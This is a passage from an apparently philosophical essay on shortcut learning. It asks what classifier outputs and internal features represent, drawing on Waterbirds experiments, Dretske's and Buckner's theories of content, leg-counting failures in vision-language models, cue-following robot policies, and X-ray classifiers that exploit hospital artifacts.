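According to Kirichenko and colleagues' summary of later work, Izmailov and others found that features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as group DRO. Qiu and others removed the need for a balanced set by retraining the last layer on held-out images and giving more weight to those with a high loss.

### How much the earlier layers lose

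Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem is in the weights, not the features. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, give reason to qualify this. They made a clean version of Waterbirds with random backgrounds, and a skewed version in which only about one image in 128 kept its random background and the rest had backgrounds that matched the bird. They trained some layers of a network on one version and some on the other at the same time, so that all the layers saw the same number of images.

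Call the earlier layers f and the last layer c, and mark each with the data it learned from. The extra error that the skew causes on clean test images is then

error(c skewed, f skewed) − error(c clean, f clean)
= [error(c skewed, f skewed) − error(c clean, f skewed)]
+ [error(c clean, f skewed) − error(c clean, f clean)].

The first bracket is the error that a clean last layer would remove. The second is the error that remains because the earlier layers have lost information about the bird. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this loss "forgetting the core feature".

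A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had an error of 2.1% with clean training and 18.2% with skewed training. A clean last layer removed about 67% of the added error, so a network with skewed earlier layers and a clean last layer would still get about 7% of images wrong. Across four network designs, a clean last layer removed between 67% and 80% of the added error. Most of the added error therefore comes from how the last layer weights the features, but between a fifth and a third comes from worse features.

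In the opposite combination, where the earlier layers learned from clean images and only the last layer learned from skewed ones, almost none of the extra error appeared. The last layer can't rely on the background unless the earlier layers have made it easy to read. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that early layers contribute mostly by encoding the proxy feature and late layers by losing the intended one. On Waterbirds, the encoding was more spread out across layers than this suggests, and in the ResNet-18 the largest share came from the block of layers just before the last.

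In related tests on CIFAR-10, Tsoy and Konstantinov kept a single skewed block and trained all the others on clean data. A skewed last layer did almost no harm because the other layers adapted to it, so it would be wrong to say that the shortcut is located in the last layer.

### When decodable information counts as representation

Fitting a new last layer is a form of probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a property from a network's internal states. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warns that it is not obvious what we can infer from a probe's success. The probe may be reading a distinction that the network represents, or it may have learned to compute that distinction from information the network has for other reasons.

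A control experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues shows that a probe can distinguish categories the network was never trained on. They made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. They trained a network from random parameters on the top half alone, so its training never involved clothes. They then fitted a probe, in the form of a new last layer, to balanced images with both halves, and it could tell coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy in the worst group. Nobody would say that the original network represented dresses, but its features for digits happened to respond to other shapes too.

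When the bottom half showed a car or a truck, the same procedure reached only 61.4%, so harder categories are more difficult to decode from a network that wasn't trained on them. If the top half matched the bottom half in 95% or 99% of training images, a probe did better than it did on the digits-only network, because the network had learned something about clothes and vehicles from the rare mismatches. With a perfect match, the probe did no better than on the digits-only network for either clothes or vehicles, though it did when the bottom half held another digit. Successful decoding is therefore evidence of a representation only to the extent that it beats such a control. For the Waterbirds networks, the suitable control would be the ImageNet network before training on Waterbirds.

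Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for an internal state to represent a property of the input when a system performs a task:

1. The state carries information about the property.
2. The system uses that information to perform the task.
3. The state can misrepresent the property.

Her examples are language models, but the conditions apply equally to images. To test the first condition, the probe needs data in which the kind of bird doesn't always match the background. On the 4,555 matching images, a probe for birds could succeed by detecting the background. The same problem affects attempts to delete information. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, report Harding's argument that one common deletion method, Iterative Null Space Projection, can't distinguish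 the property researchers intend to delete from a confounding one.

The second condition excludes the dresses, because the digits network didn't use them. It seems to include the birds, since the Waterbirds networks classified birds on grey with their original last layers. But the answer depends on which images make up the task. If we set b to 0.5 for every image, the network that outputs "waterbird" when 0.4b + 0.6g > 0.5 loses its information about the bird. A clear waterbird on open water then scores 0.8 and a landbird in a forest scores 0.2, so the network still labels matching images correctly. On grey, where g is 0.5, every bird scores 0.5 and the network can no longer tell waterbirds from landbirds. If the task includes only matching images, as under a perfect confound, deleting the information about the bird does no measurable harm, and one could conclude that the network doesn't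 use it.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) criticises Harding's conditions for depending on a task, which makes claims about what a system represents less general. This dependence causes a more specific problem for shortcut learning, because people disagree about what the network's task is. The best response is probably to check whether the bird changes the output on any images the network can process, and report how often it does.

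The third condition is that the state could be wrong. Suppose an image of a crow is so blurred that the bird feature takes the value it usually has for cormorants, so the network outputs "waterbird". If the feature is about birds, it misrepresents the crow, and that error explains the wrong label. An experimenter could produce the same effect by raising b directly. A bird feature in an ordinary Waterbirds network plausibly meets all three conditions, even though the last layer gives it too little weight to classify many mismatched images correctly.

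*Representation in large language models* rejects the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. With the landbird on the lake, for example, the bird feature is correctly low and the background feature is correctly high, but the output is still "waterbird", and we have to mention the weights to explain why. But Harding's condition requires only that a state be able to misrepresent, so a failure without any false feature doesn't refute it.

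### Correct features and a disputed output

This suggests a compromise in which the network represents both the bird and the background correctly, and only its output is false. The compromise explains why the network does so well on grey backgrounds, which is hard to understand if training gave it only a concept of water. It also answers part of Boge's objection to attributing concepts to networks, because the bird feature is useful in more than one setting.

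Someone who thinks the network is wrong might go further and argue that the output contradicts the network's own information, because one of its states indicates a landbird while its output is "waterbird". If a birdwatcher noticed a bird's short beak and perching feet but still called it a duck because of the lake, we would say she was mistaken by her own standards.

This argument assumes what it is meant to prove, because the network's output conflicts with its bird feature only if the output is about birds. If the output is about backgrounds, it agrees with the background feature. Similarly, a weather station might contain an accurate thermometer and an accurate barometer, and have a single needle that depends on both. The thermometer wouldn't make the needle a faulty temperature gauge. To call it one, we would need to know what the needle was for, or what else the station did with it.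 The birdwatcher differs because she already had the word "duck" and knew which of her observations were relevant to it.

The reversed task illustrates the difficulty. Suppose birds and backgrounds are perfectly confounded in training, and a single network has a feature for each and uses both to produce its output. If having a correct bird feature made its output for the landbird on the lake wrong, then having a correct background feature would make the opposite output wrong too.

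Part of the confusion comes from the word "feature". Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use it both for a vehicle inside a network and for the vehicle's content, a property of the input. Kirichenko and colleagues say that networks learn core features. Their experiments establish that a last layer can recover the kind of bird from vehicles inside the network, but they don't establish the content of the output, which is a different vehicle.

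The features do count against the claim that the output correctly reports the background, since that claim requires the background to be what caused the response in training. In a network that adds a bird score and a background score, the bird contributes to nearly every response, and the output "waterbird" for a gull on a grey background can't be a correct report of water.

### Buckner's forward-looking theory

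Perhaps what an output means depends on what the system would learn next, if its present features don't determine the meaning. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2021) bases content on how a system would revise its representations after detecting an error. Buckner contrasts this with backward-looking theories, which base content on evolution or a learning period.

Buckner argues that Dretske faces a dilemma. Dretske's strict definition of information gives a state a definite content, but it requires perfect correlation. Real learners hardly ever achieve that, as Cummins also objected, and they can keep improving for decades. If a weaker correlation is enough, errors during learning are possible, but too many properties qualify as the content. In Buckner's example, a state that controls a bird's feeding might correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small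 dark moving specks, and reward depends to some extent on all of them.

In Buckner's alternative, a state currently responds to some set of features in an environment. It represents the property that it would very probably come to indicate better there if properly functioning error-correction learning changed it at all. The state can be in error because the features it responds to now can be a poor guide to that property. The learner's abilities limit how much error is possible.

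The learner must detect its errors without being told what its internal state represents. Buckner relies on predictive learning, in which a system predicts its next input and compares the prediction with what arrives. Suppose an animal takes a plastic decoy for a duck. From earlier experience, it expects quacking and feathers. When these don't come, it has evidence of a mistake and may give more weight to quacking in future. Changes that reduce prediction errors tend to last, and in most simple cases they lead the learner towards tracking natural kinds, because members of a kind share many features that predict one another.

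Buckner's three-year-old daughter called the first tiger she saw a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so no earlier period of perfect performance could fix the content of her concept. But she would very probably learn the difference once she noticed her mistake, so on his theory her concept was already about cats. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets and never learns has no content of this kind, although Buckner allows that simpler kinds of content may come from evolution or conditioning.

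The theory also suggests experiments. Ravens hide food more carefully when another raven is watching, but they might be responding only to the other bird's line of gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner taught ravens to watch through a peephole as someone hid food, and then to steal it. Later, when a peephole was open and the ravens could hear but not see another raven behind it, they hid their own food as if they were being watched. Since they had no gaze to respond to, Buckner concludes that they represented seeing and had picked up a new sign of it. A waterbird detector would do the equivalent if it started using a bird's call or the way it takes off, without anyone supplying labels for them.

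### Frozen, retrained and learning in use

Once developers stop updating its parameters, a network can keep mislabeling landbirds on lakes for years. Buckner holds that if an agent can't improve despite clear evidence of its mistakes, we shouldn't credit it with representing anything beyond what it can discriminate at its best. On this view, a frozen classifier is like the frog. It may represent something modest, perhaps an appearance that combines bird and background, but its errors give us no reason to say that it represented waterbirds.

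A defender could point to the words "if it changed at all". The frozen network would change if training resumed, and on the original training set the 240 exceptions would push it towards learning about birds. But the network can't resume its own training, so whether it learns about birds, backgrounds or tumours in X-rays depends on the data the developers use next.

Training with labels doesn't clearly qualify either, even while it is going on. Buckner sets supervised models aside because they need a programmer or some other source of right answers, and that source would supply what a theory of content should explain. This restricts what can explain content from scratch, but it doesn't show that a system trained on labels has no content. His own examples are less strict. William James, he reports, learned to tell claret from Burgundy by trying to predict the correct labels, and children usually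 learn about tigers because someone corrects them. James and the child differ from the classifier because they treat the label as one more thing they can anticipate and check, along with tastes and stripes. The classifier's training algorithm compares its output with the label for it, then stops running when training ends.

A network that engineers retrain falls between the frozen classifier and the child. Retraining the last layer makes the output track birds more closely, but this doesn't show that it restores an old meaning, even if the correction is quick or leaves most of the network alone. In the earlier results, the network trained under a perfect confound had usable features for both birds and backgrounds, so engineers could presumably have made a good lake detector by fitting a new last layer to background labels. These two corrections couldn't both reveal what the output originally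 represented. A new last layer also turned a digit classifier into a fairly good classifier of coats and dresses, which plainly gave its output a new content.

The answer may differ for the features and the output. If the bird feature met Harding's conditions before the retraining, it already represented birds, and the retraining reveals this by showing what the feature can do. But Kirichenko and colleagues discarded the old last layer and fitted a new one, so the new output may have inherited only its name from the old one. Someone can still use the functional argument that the old output was about birds because the labels were, but the retraining adds no evidence for it.

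Buckner's theory gives a more general test, which is how probable the correction was. He accepts that a series of improbable revisions could move a state away from one property and towards another, and says that its content would then have changed. The correction wasn't probable at all for the network alone, since nothing in it would have collected a balanced set of birds. If a company routinely looks for mislabelled birds and retrains the network every month, the correction was nearly certain. But then the system that detects and recovers from errors includes the company's staff, and the content belongs to that larger system.

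A classifier that kept learning in use would be a better candidate. For example, a camera on a lake shore might predict the next few seconds of video and adjust itself when it is wrong. One of its internal states activates when it detects a bird against water, and makes it predict swimming and diving. A sparrow landing on a post triggers this state, but then flies off to a hedge. If the camera responds to such failures by giving more weight to bills and feet, then on Buckner's theory the state represented waterbirds even when the sparrow triggered it, and the camera was wrong about the sparrow.

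The result depends on what the state helps to predict and where the camera is. If the camera used the same state mostly to predict ripples and reflections, its errors would push the state towards water, and the sparrow on the post would not count as an error. On a lake that only waterbirds visit, no prediction would fail because of a mismatch between bird and background, so nothing would push the state towards one rather than the other. Buckner discusses this situation using James's view that we would hardly distinguish cold from wet if everything cold were wet and everything wet were cold.

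Two identical cameras could therefore have different contents because someone is about to install one beside a remote lake and the other in a city park. The functional theory had a similar consequence for two identical networks whose labels came from different teams. Buckner can reply that any theory of this kind makes content depend on an environment, and that his at least lets us test the claim by watching how the camera changes. But for a camera trained in one place and used in another, we still have to decide which environment counts. If the place of training counts, a perfect confound leaves the content open, while if the place of use counts, the content may change when someone moves the camera, before it has photographed a new bird.

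## Whether a system with many uses for a category can be wrong by its own standard

The camera on the lake shore could be wrong about a sparrow because it used its bird state to predict what the bird would do next. An ordinary Waterbirds network makes no further use of its output. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an online forum, discusses what this means for researchers who study neural networks' internal states. One speaker, Steve, considers a simple classifier that labels a raccoon as a cat. He thinks we can call this a misrepresentation only because of our background standard that the classifier should pick out real cats. He compares it to a false sentence in Wikipedia, which misrepresents the world only through its readers. A theory of content should explain how a system could be wrong "by its own lights".

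A commenter replies with the example of someone who sees a cow at night, which activates a neuron that normally responds to horses. The commenter considers this a mistake if and only if the neuron's activity causes the person to make bad predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal. If they confidently expect a horse and then see a cow, they were wrong. But if they expect brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, the neuron may mean "horse or cow at night".

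This is a promising answer to the disjunction problem because the two candidate meanings lead to different expectations. It resembles Buckner's theory, but that theory depends on what a learner would come to track after noticing its errors. The commenter's test requires only a false prediction, so a camera that never learned anything new could still fail it.

The test is too simple as stated. Someone who correctly recognises a horse may wrongly expect it to eat a carrot, and someone who mistakes a cow for a horse may not make any predictions about it. We can solve the second problem by including the predictions the person would make if asked. To solve the first, we have to look at many predictions together. If only the carrot prediction is false, the person probably has a mistaken belief about horses, but if most of the predictions are false, the animal probably isn't a horse.

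If we apply the test literally, a Waterbirds network never makes a mistake, because its output causes no predictions and so can't cause a bad one. This doesn't support the view that the network correctly applies a concept of backgrounds. On that view the network can still mistake a blue tarpaulin for water, and the test rules out that mistake too. We could count the output itself as a prediction, but then we would have to know whether it predicts a kind of bird, a background or a label, which is the original question. A camera that predicts the next frame of a video doesn't raise this problem, because we can check its prediction against the next frame.

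Another commenter imagines a child who describes Santa as a desert animal, related to spiders, with a poisonous sting. We would conclude that the child meant a scorpion and had the name wrong. A child who says that Santa wears red, brings presents and physically exists is talking about Santa, and is wrong only about his existence. So the more a speaker does with a word, the easier it is to tell a false belief from an unusual meaning. By the same reasoning, a model that can describe, point to and count legs gives us more evidence of what its word "leg" means than a classifier gives us of what its label "waterbird" means.

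### Counting the legs of altered animals

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five of them on pictures of animals with an extra leg. They used an image generator to make side views of common animals and then add the leg. They kept 91 pictures in which the legs were clearly visible (23 of three-legged birds and 68 of five-legged mammals). They showed the models each picture at three sizes and asked "How many legs does this animal have?" or told them to count the legs.

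The models correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures, including logos, flags and game boards. On the altered animals, they were right only 2.12% of the time, and 94.14% of their answers gave the usual number of legs. Two later models, GPT-5 and Grok-4, got 4.76% and 2.56% right.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of new images. Each pair had a normal picture and a copy with an unusual number of some part, such as a parrot with four legs or a car with six wheels. The models chose each answer from four numbers, mostly with their reasoning modes switched off.

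| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People, correct | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Models, correct | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Models, usual number | 91.6% (the correct answer) | 39.1% |
| Models, another wrong number | 8.4% | 11.4% |

The 2026 models did far better than the 2.12% in the earlier study, but this doesn't measure progress because the two studies used different pictures, parts to count and forms of question. The new study does show that the tendency persists, since the usual number made up 77% of the errors on altered pictures. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned on reasoning in four models, average accuracy on these pictures rose by only 3.8 percentage points.

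This looks like a shortcut that uses the kind of animal as the proxy feature. Almost all dogs in photographs have four legs, so a model can answer correctly by recognising the dog. Alzahrani and colleagues found that replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests the model recognises the subject from the picture.

Poor counting may explain some of the errors. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports that current models count up to four dots almost perfectly. But the largest number that GPT-5 mini could count fairly reliably fell from seven to two when its hidden reasoning was switched off. In *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that no model scored above 60% on counting objects in images, although their questions came from students who had looked for things that chatbots got wrong. Neither result explains why the wrong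 answers so often match the usual number.

### Whether "four" could be the right answer

Dogs have four legs, and this remains true when one dog has five. Someone defending the models could therefore say that they took the question to be about dogs in general and answered it correctly. People do sometimes use "this animal" to refer to a species.

If this were the explanation, clearer instructions should have solved the problem. Vo and colleagues told the models to answer only from what was visible, not from prior knowledge, and average accuracy across all their tasks rose by 1.87 points. Alzahrani and colleagues told their models that some images had unrealistic counts, and accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

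Models also gave the usual number more often when parts were missing (64–67% of pictures) than when parts were added (22–36%). A model describing the species would have given the usual number in both cases. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups contain different parts, but it suggests that the picture influences the answer and that models sometimes give the species' usual number despite what the picture shows.

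The strongest evidence is that the same model can be prompted to use the word successfully. Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 one normal and one altered animal, told it how many legs each had, and hinted that the next animal had an unusual number. Its accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%. If "leg" had meant something narrower in the original question, such as a leg that the species normally has, its meaning would have had to change when the hint appeared. A simpler explanation is that "leg" meant leg throughout and the hint stopped the model from relying on the species.

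The same treatment had a different effect on o4-mini. It gave the usual number in 13.04% of its answers, down from 97.25%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. This is weaker evidence that it could apply the word "leg" to the picture, though people can also know what a word means and still count badly.

### Different parts of one model

The argument from varied use assumes that a model's different abilities rely on the same meaning. A person who says that a dog has four legs and then points to five has made a mistake they can recognise. It is less clear that a conflict between a model's verbal answer and its pointing is a mistake by the model's own standard, because the two may not rely on the same meaning.

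Vo and colleagues also tested models that can mark places in an image. One of these, Molmo-72B, was right about 48.90% of the altered animals overall, but 90.11% of those where it pointed to the legs. The researchers did not choose when the model pointed, so the higher figure may partly reflect easier pictures or clearer requests. Even so, the model's answers to questions using the same word were much more accurate when it located each leg.

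In another experiment, Vo and colleagues trained probes on the internal states of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model that passes the output of an image encoder to a language model. The probes were trained to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals. The table compares the probes' results with the model's own answers, and with the results for pictures of four or five rectangles.

| | Mammals | Rectangles |
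|---|---|---|
| Probe on the image encoder's output | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 100% |
| The full model's answers | 49.71% | 65.52% |

The model answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, although information about the fifth leg was still available in its last layer. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the image encoder has detected. The result for rectangles suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because the model was also poor at reporting a number when no familiar animal could mislead it. As with the Waterbirds features, a successful probe doesn't show that the model itself represents the number of legs.

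If it does, we could say that the model is wrong by its own standard, because its answer conflicts with information it already has. But perhaps the image encoder is describing this dog, while the language model is describing what people usually write about dogs. This would extend Mallory's account of word embeddings, on which an embedding can be accurate about how people use a word without being accurate about the world. Steve similarly remarks in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* that a language model that produces a false sentence may still be doing well at predicting the next tokens, or pieces of text.

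The false-prediction test doesn't settle this. During training, the next token in the text shows whether a prediction was right. When the model answers a user, its own output becomes the next token, so no existing text can show that "four" was wrong. The test is easier to apply if the model then uses its answer, for instance to predict how many shoes the dog would need. If it predicts four and one foot is left bare, its answer about the legs has led to a false prediction about this dog.

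### Robots that follow the cue instead of the instruction

A word such as "left" has a practical use for a robot because it should change what the robot does. *When Listening Becomes Easier* examines robot policies, the programs that choose a robot's movements from camera images and a verbal instruction. In training, each instruction always came with the same visual cue. In the demonstrations on a physical robot, for example, the green cup always went on the right-hand target and the purple cup on the left-hand one. A policy could therefore learn to choose the side from the cup's colour and ignore the instruction.

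If T is the instructed task and Z is the cue, the training examples were (T_A, Z_A) and (T_B, Z_B). The test swapped the cues to give (T_A, Z_B) and (T_B, Z_A), so a robot might have to put the purple cup on the right. The shortcut rate is the percentage of these crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that went with the cue in training. It doesn't include trials in which the robot attempts the instructed task but fails to grasp the cup, so it separates following the wrong signal from clumsiness.

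| Cue | Policy | Success, matching trials | Success, crossed trials | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle (simulated) | π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| Camera angle (simulated) | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| Background colour (simulated) | π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Background colour (simulated) | SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| Cup colour (physical robot) | SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Cup colour and background (physical robot) | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |

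We shouldn't treat every failure on crossed trials as a shortcut. In simulation, SmolVLA nearly always failed these trials, but never by attempting the task that went with the cue. Both policies learned from the same demonstrations, so the difference between them must come from their designs and earlier training.

π0 goes wherever the background indicates, whatever the instruction, so it seems to ignore the word "left" rather than take it to mean "right". A policy that took "left" to mean "right" would go the wrong way whatever the background. The vision-language model inside π0 learned from images and text before it controlled a robot, and "left" may have its ordinary meaning there. But that doesn't give the word any influence over the arm or show what the states that control the arm represent.

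In the forum dialogue, Steve distinguishes representations of how the world is from representations of how a system would like it to be. A robot that puts the cup on the wrong target may have represented the cup and both targets accurately but pursued the wrong goal. It has failed to carry out the instruction, but to show that it was wrong about the world, we would need further evidence, such as a false prediction about where the cup would end up.

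The researchers also blocked, one layer at a time, the connections that carry each kind of input to the policy's choice of action. In the early layers, visual information moved the choice towards the cue. In SmolVLA's later layers, the instruction moved it back, but in policies prone to shortcuts this correction was weak or went the wrong way. A commenter on the forum dialogue suggests that later circuitry might similarly correct a cat detector that responds to raccoons. A mistaken state in one part of a model therefore doesn't show that the whole model is mistaken.

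In a further experiment, *When Listening Becomes Easier* added a training penalty that kept changing how the policy encoded the cue, which made the instruction more reliable than the cue. In the camera-angle test, π0's shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0% and its success on crossed trials rose to 48%. Probes could still decode the cue from the visual features, so the policies still encoded the cue but no longer followed it.

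### When many uses count as one

A model's fluency can make the argument from varied use seem stronger than it is. Suppose we compare two hypotheses about the answers a model gives to questions about legs. On the first, they are about the legs in the picture, and on the second, they are about the number that is normal for the species. Each correct answer about an ordinary dog changes the odds between them by the factor

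P(answer | legs in the picture) / P(answer | normal number for the species).

If both hypotheses predict "four" with the same probability, each such answer multiplies the odds by 1, and even a thousand leave them unchanged. The perfect scores on unaltered pictures therefore provide almost no evidence about what the answers mean. The same is true across tasks, because a model could describe a dog's legs, count them and answer questions about them by first recognising the dog. All these abilities would depend on one shortcut.

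A model's other uses of "leg" can help show whether it was wrong by its own standard only if they separate the number of legs from the species, such as pointing to a fifth leg or counting correctly after a hint. GPT-4.1 often counted correctly after a hint, so it is reasonable to call its original answers mistakes about legs. If a model gave the species' usual number however we asked, we would have to rely on what "leg" means to the people whose words it learned from.

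## What each description says about the classifier's successes and their repair

A model's answer that an ordinary dog has four legs is correct even if the model only recognised the dog and never counted its legs. So the dispute over what an output means also affects how we describe a classifier's successes. Suppose a network labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia" because it recognises the hospital, and the patient does have pneumonia. If the output means that the patient has pneumonia, it is true partly by luck. If it means that the image comes from a hospital where pneumonia is common, it is true with little luck involved, but none of the network's outputs are diagnoses.

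### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, built the pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues use as an example. They had 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

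The table shows each network's AUC on new images. The AUC is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
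| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

Training on both hospitals barely changed how well the network ranked patients within either one, yet it scored 0.931 on the pooled images. Most of that advantage must come from telling the hospitals apart. In the full data, 91.5% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 79.9% of the others came from NIH, so a program that ranked images by hospital alone would have an AUC of

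(0.915 + 0.799) / 2 ≈ 0.86.

Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 on their test images by scoring each image only by the disease's prevalence at its hospital. Within one hospital, this method would give every image the same score, and its AUC would be 0.5. The network did better than that, so it also used something that varied between patients. Even if an output's meaning is determined by what causes it, the network's output can't have meant only "from a high-prevalence hospital".

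### True outputs that fall short of knowledge

Dretske bases his theory of knowledge on the same definition of information as his account of concepts. He holds that someone knows that s is F when the information that s is F causes them to believe it. Suppose you see Jimmy come through the door and believe that he is home. If it could have been his twin brother Johnny, you don't know that it is Jimmy, even if Johnny rarely comes home this early. Your belief is true, but you would have had the same belief if Johnny had walked in.

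For a network that goes by the hospital, patients with clear lungs correspond to Johnny. They aren't even rare, and make up 65.8% of the Mount Sinai images. At NIH, the same network would label every image clear and be right 98.8% of the time. This resembles another of Dretske's examples, a lottery with a million tickets, in which each ticket holder can be almost certain of losing but doesn't know it before the draw.

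An X-ray can also contain the information that a patient has pneumonia without that information causing the network's output. Dretske imagines a friend who has agreed to signal their arrival by knocking three times, pausing, and knocking three times more. If any knock would have convinced you that your friend had arrived, you don't know that they have, even when you hear the right pattern. Similarly, an X-ray may clearly show pneumonia while the network responds to the metal token in the corner.

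But relying on a shortcut in some cases does not make every success lucky. Dretske describes a gullible person who would believe you if you said there were three elephants in your backyard, but who still knows they are there when he sees them himself. A network might likewise respond to the lungs in one image and the token in another, and its AUC would not show which successes were lucky.

If the output means "from a high-prevalence hospital", the hospital-driven successes would instead come close to Dretske's standard for knowledge. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify hospitals got only 14 of 30,450 images from Mount Sinai and NIH wrong. However, no doctor had asked what kind of hospital an image came from.

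### Whether one hospital is a stable condition

If Johnny had emigrated, it would seem pedantic to deny that you could recognise Jimmy. Dretske's channel conditions allow for this, because they are circumstances that we can reasonably treat as fixed. A developer might therefore argue that a correlation that holds throughout one hospital is a channel condition there, so a classifier that relies on it can supply knowledge.

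The hospital can't serve as a cue in this case, because it is the same for every patient. The classifier would need a cue that varies within the hospital, and Zech and colleagues found one at Mount Sinai. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with their colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images later.

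Even if those rates never changed, 41.1% would fall far short of the certainty that Dretske requires. Channel conditions can rule out a broken scanner, but not the 58.9% of ward images without pneumonia. A stable correlation makes the classifier's average performance predictable, but it doesn't turn individual correct classifications into knowledge.

The correlation may not be stable either. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which ran until January 2022. The periods overlap, so the passage of time may not be the cause. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* warns that wear, software updates and maintenance can become correlated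 with a diagnosis even when researchers use a single device, especially if they enrol one group of patients after another. A hospital that relied on such a correlation would have to keep checking it.

### COVID-19 and a perfect confound

Early datasets for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays usually took positive and negative images from different sources, so any mark that distinguished the sources also perfectly predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) built a dataset this way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, many of them figures from scientific papers, and their negative images came from the 112,120 NIH X-rays.

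For Dretske, a match like this is a coincidence and carries no information, as when all the spheres happen to be plastic. The style of the letter that marks the left or right side of an X-ray doesn't depend on whether the patient is infected. On his theory, if a network relied on the letter's style, its correct answers would all have been luck, including those on held-out images from the same sources.

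When DeGrave and colleagues tested their network on X-rays from Spain, it lost half of its predictive performance. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so the network might have learned a different but genuine concept, such as COVID-19 that is visible on an X-ray. To check this, the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the gap remained. They also swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative image. This raised the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image about a millionfold, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

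They also trained a network on the Spanish images, where the positives and negatives came from the same region, and it also did badly on images from the other dataset. They concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of the disease. DeGrave told Diagnostic Imaging, in *Shortcuts are bad even for AI*, that hospitals had probably not used the models the researchers tested, because doctors were diagnosing COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

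### How common such shortcuts still are

Recent models still encode hospital differences. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined 20 encoders, which turn small images of tissue into lists of numbers for other classifiers to use. On Camelyon, a benchmark of 20,400 images of lymph-node tissue, a simple classifier could identify the medical centre from every encoder's numbers with a balanced accuracy of at least 91%.

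Encoding the centre does no harm if the tissue matters more, so Grisi and colleagues compared distances. For each image, let a be the average distance to the five nearest images with the same diagnosis from another centre, and b the average distance to the five nearest with a different diagnosis from the same centre. Their margin is

(b − a) / (b + a),

which is negative when sharing a centre brings images closer than sharing a diagnosis. The typical margin was negative for seven of the 20 encoders on Camelyon, for one on a second benchmark and for none on a third. But every encoder had some images with negative margins, and on Camelyon the share ranged from 9% to 99%. Encoders with lower margins also tended to lose more accuracy when the researchers trained classifiers on data in which centre and diagnosis were correlated.

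*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested four existing chest X-ray models by using an image generator to add one disease to normal X-rays. All four changed their predictions for other diseases too. Some of these changes may have been correct, because the generator often enlarged the heart when asked to add something else.

### Three repairs

Each description of the pneumonia detector suggests a different repair. If the output means pneumonia, the network's predictions have relied on poor evidence, and it needs training data in which hospital and disease are not correlated. If the output means "from a high-prevalence hospital", the network already classifies patients well, and the developers should restate the task or rename the output. If training didn't settle what the output means, it seems safest to use the network only where the correlation holds and the candidate meanings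 mostly apply to the same patients.

Zech and colleagues tested what happens when hospital does not predict disease in the training data. They made five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, and varied each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases while keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
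|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

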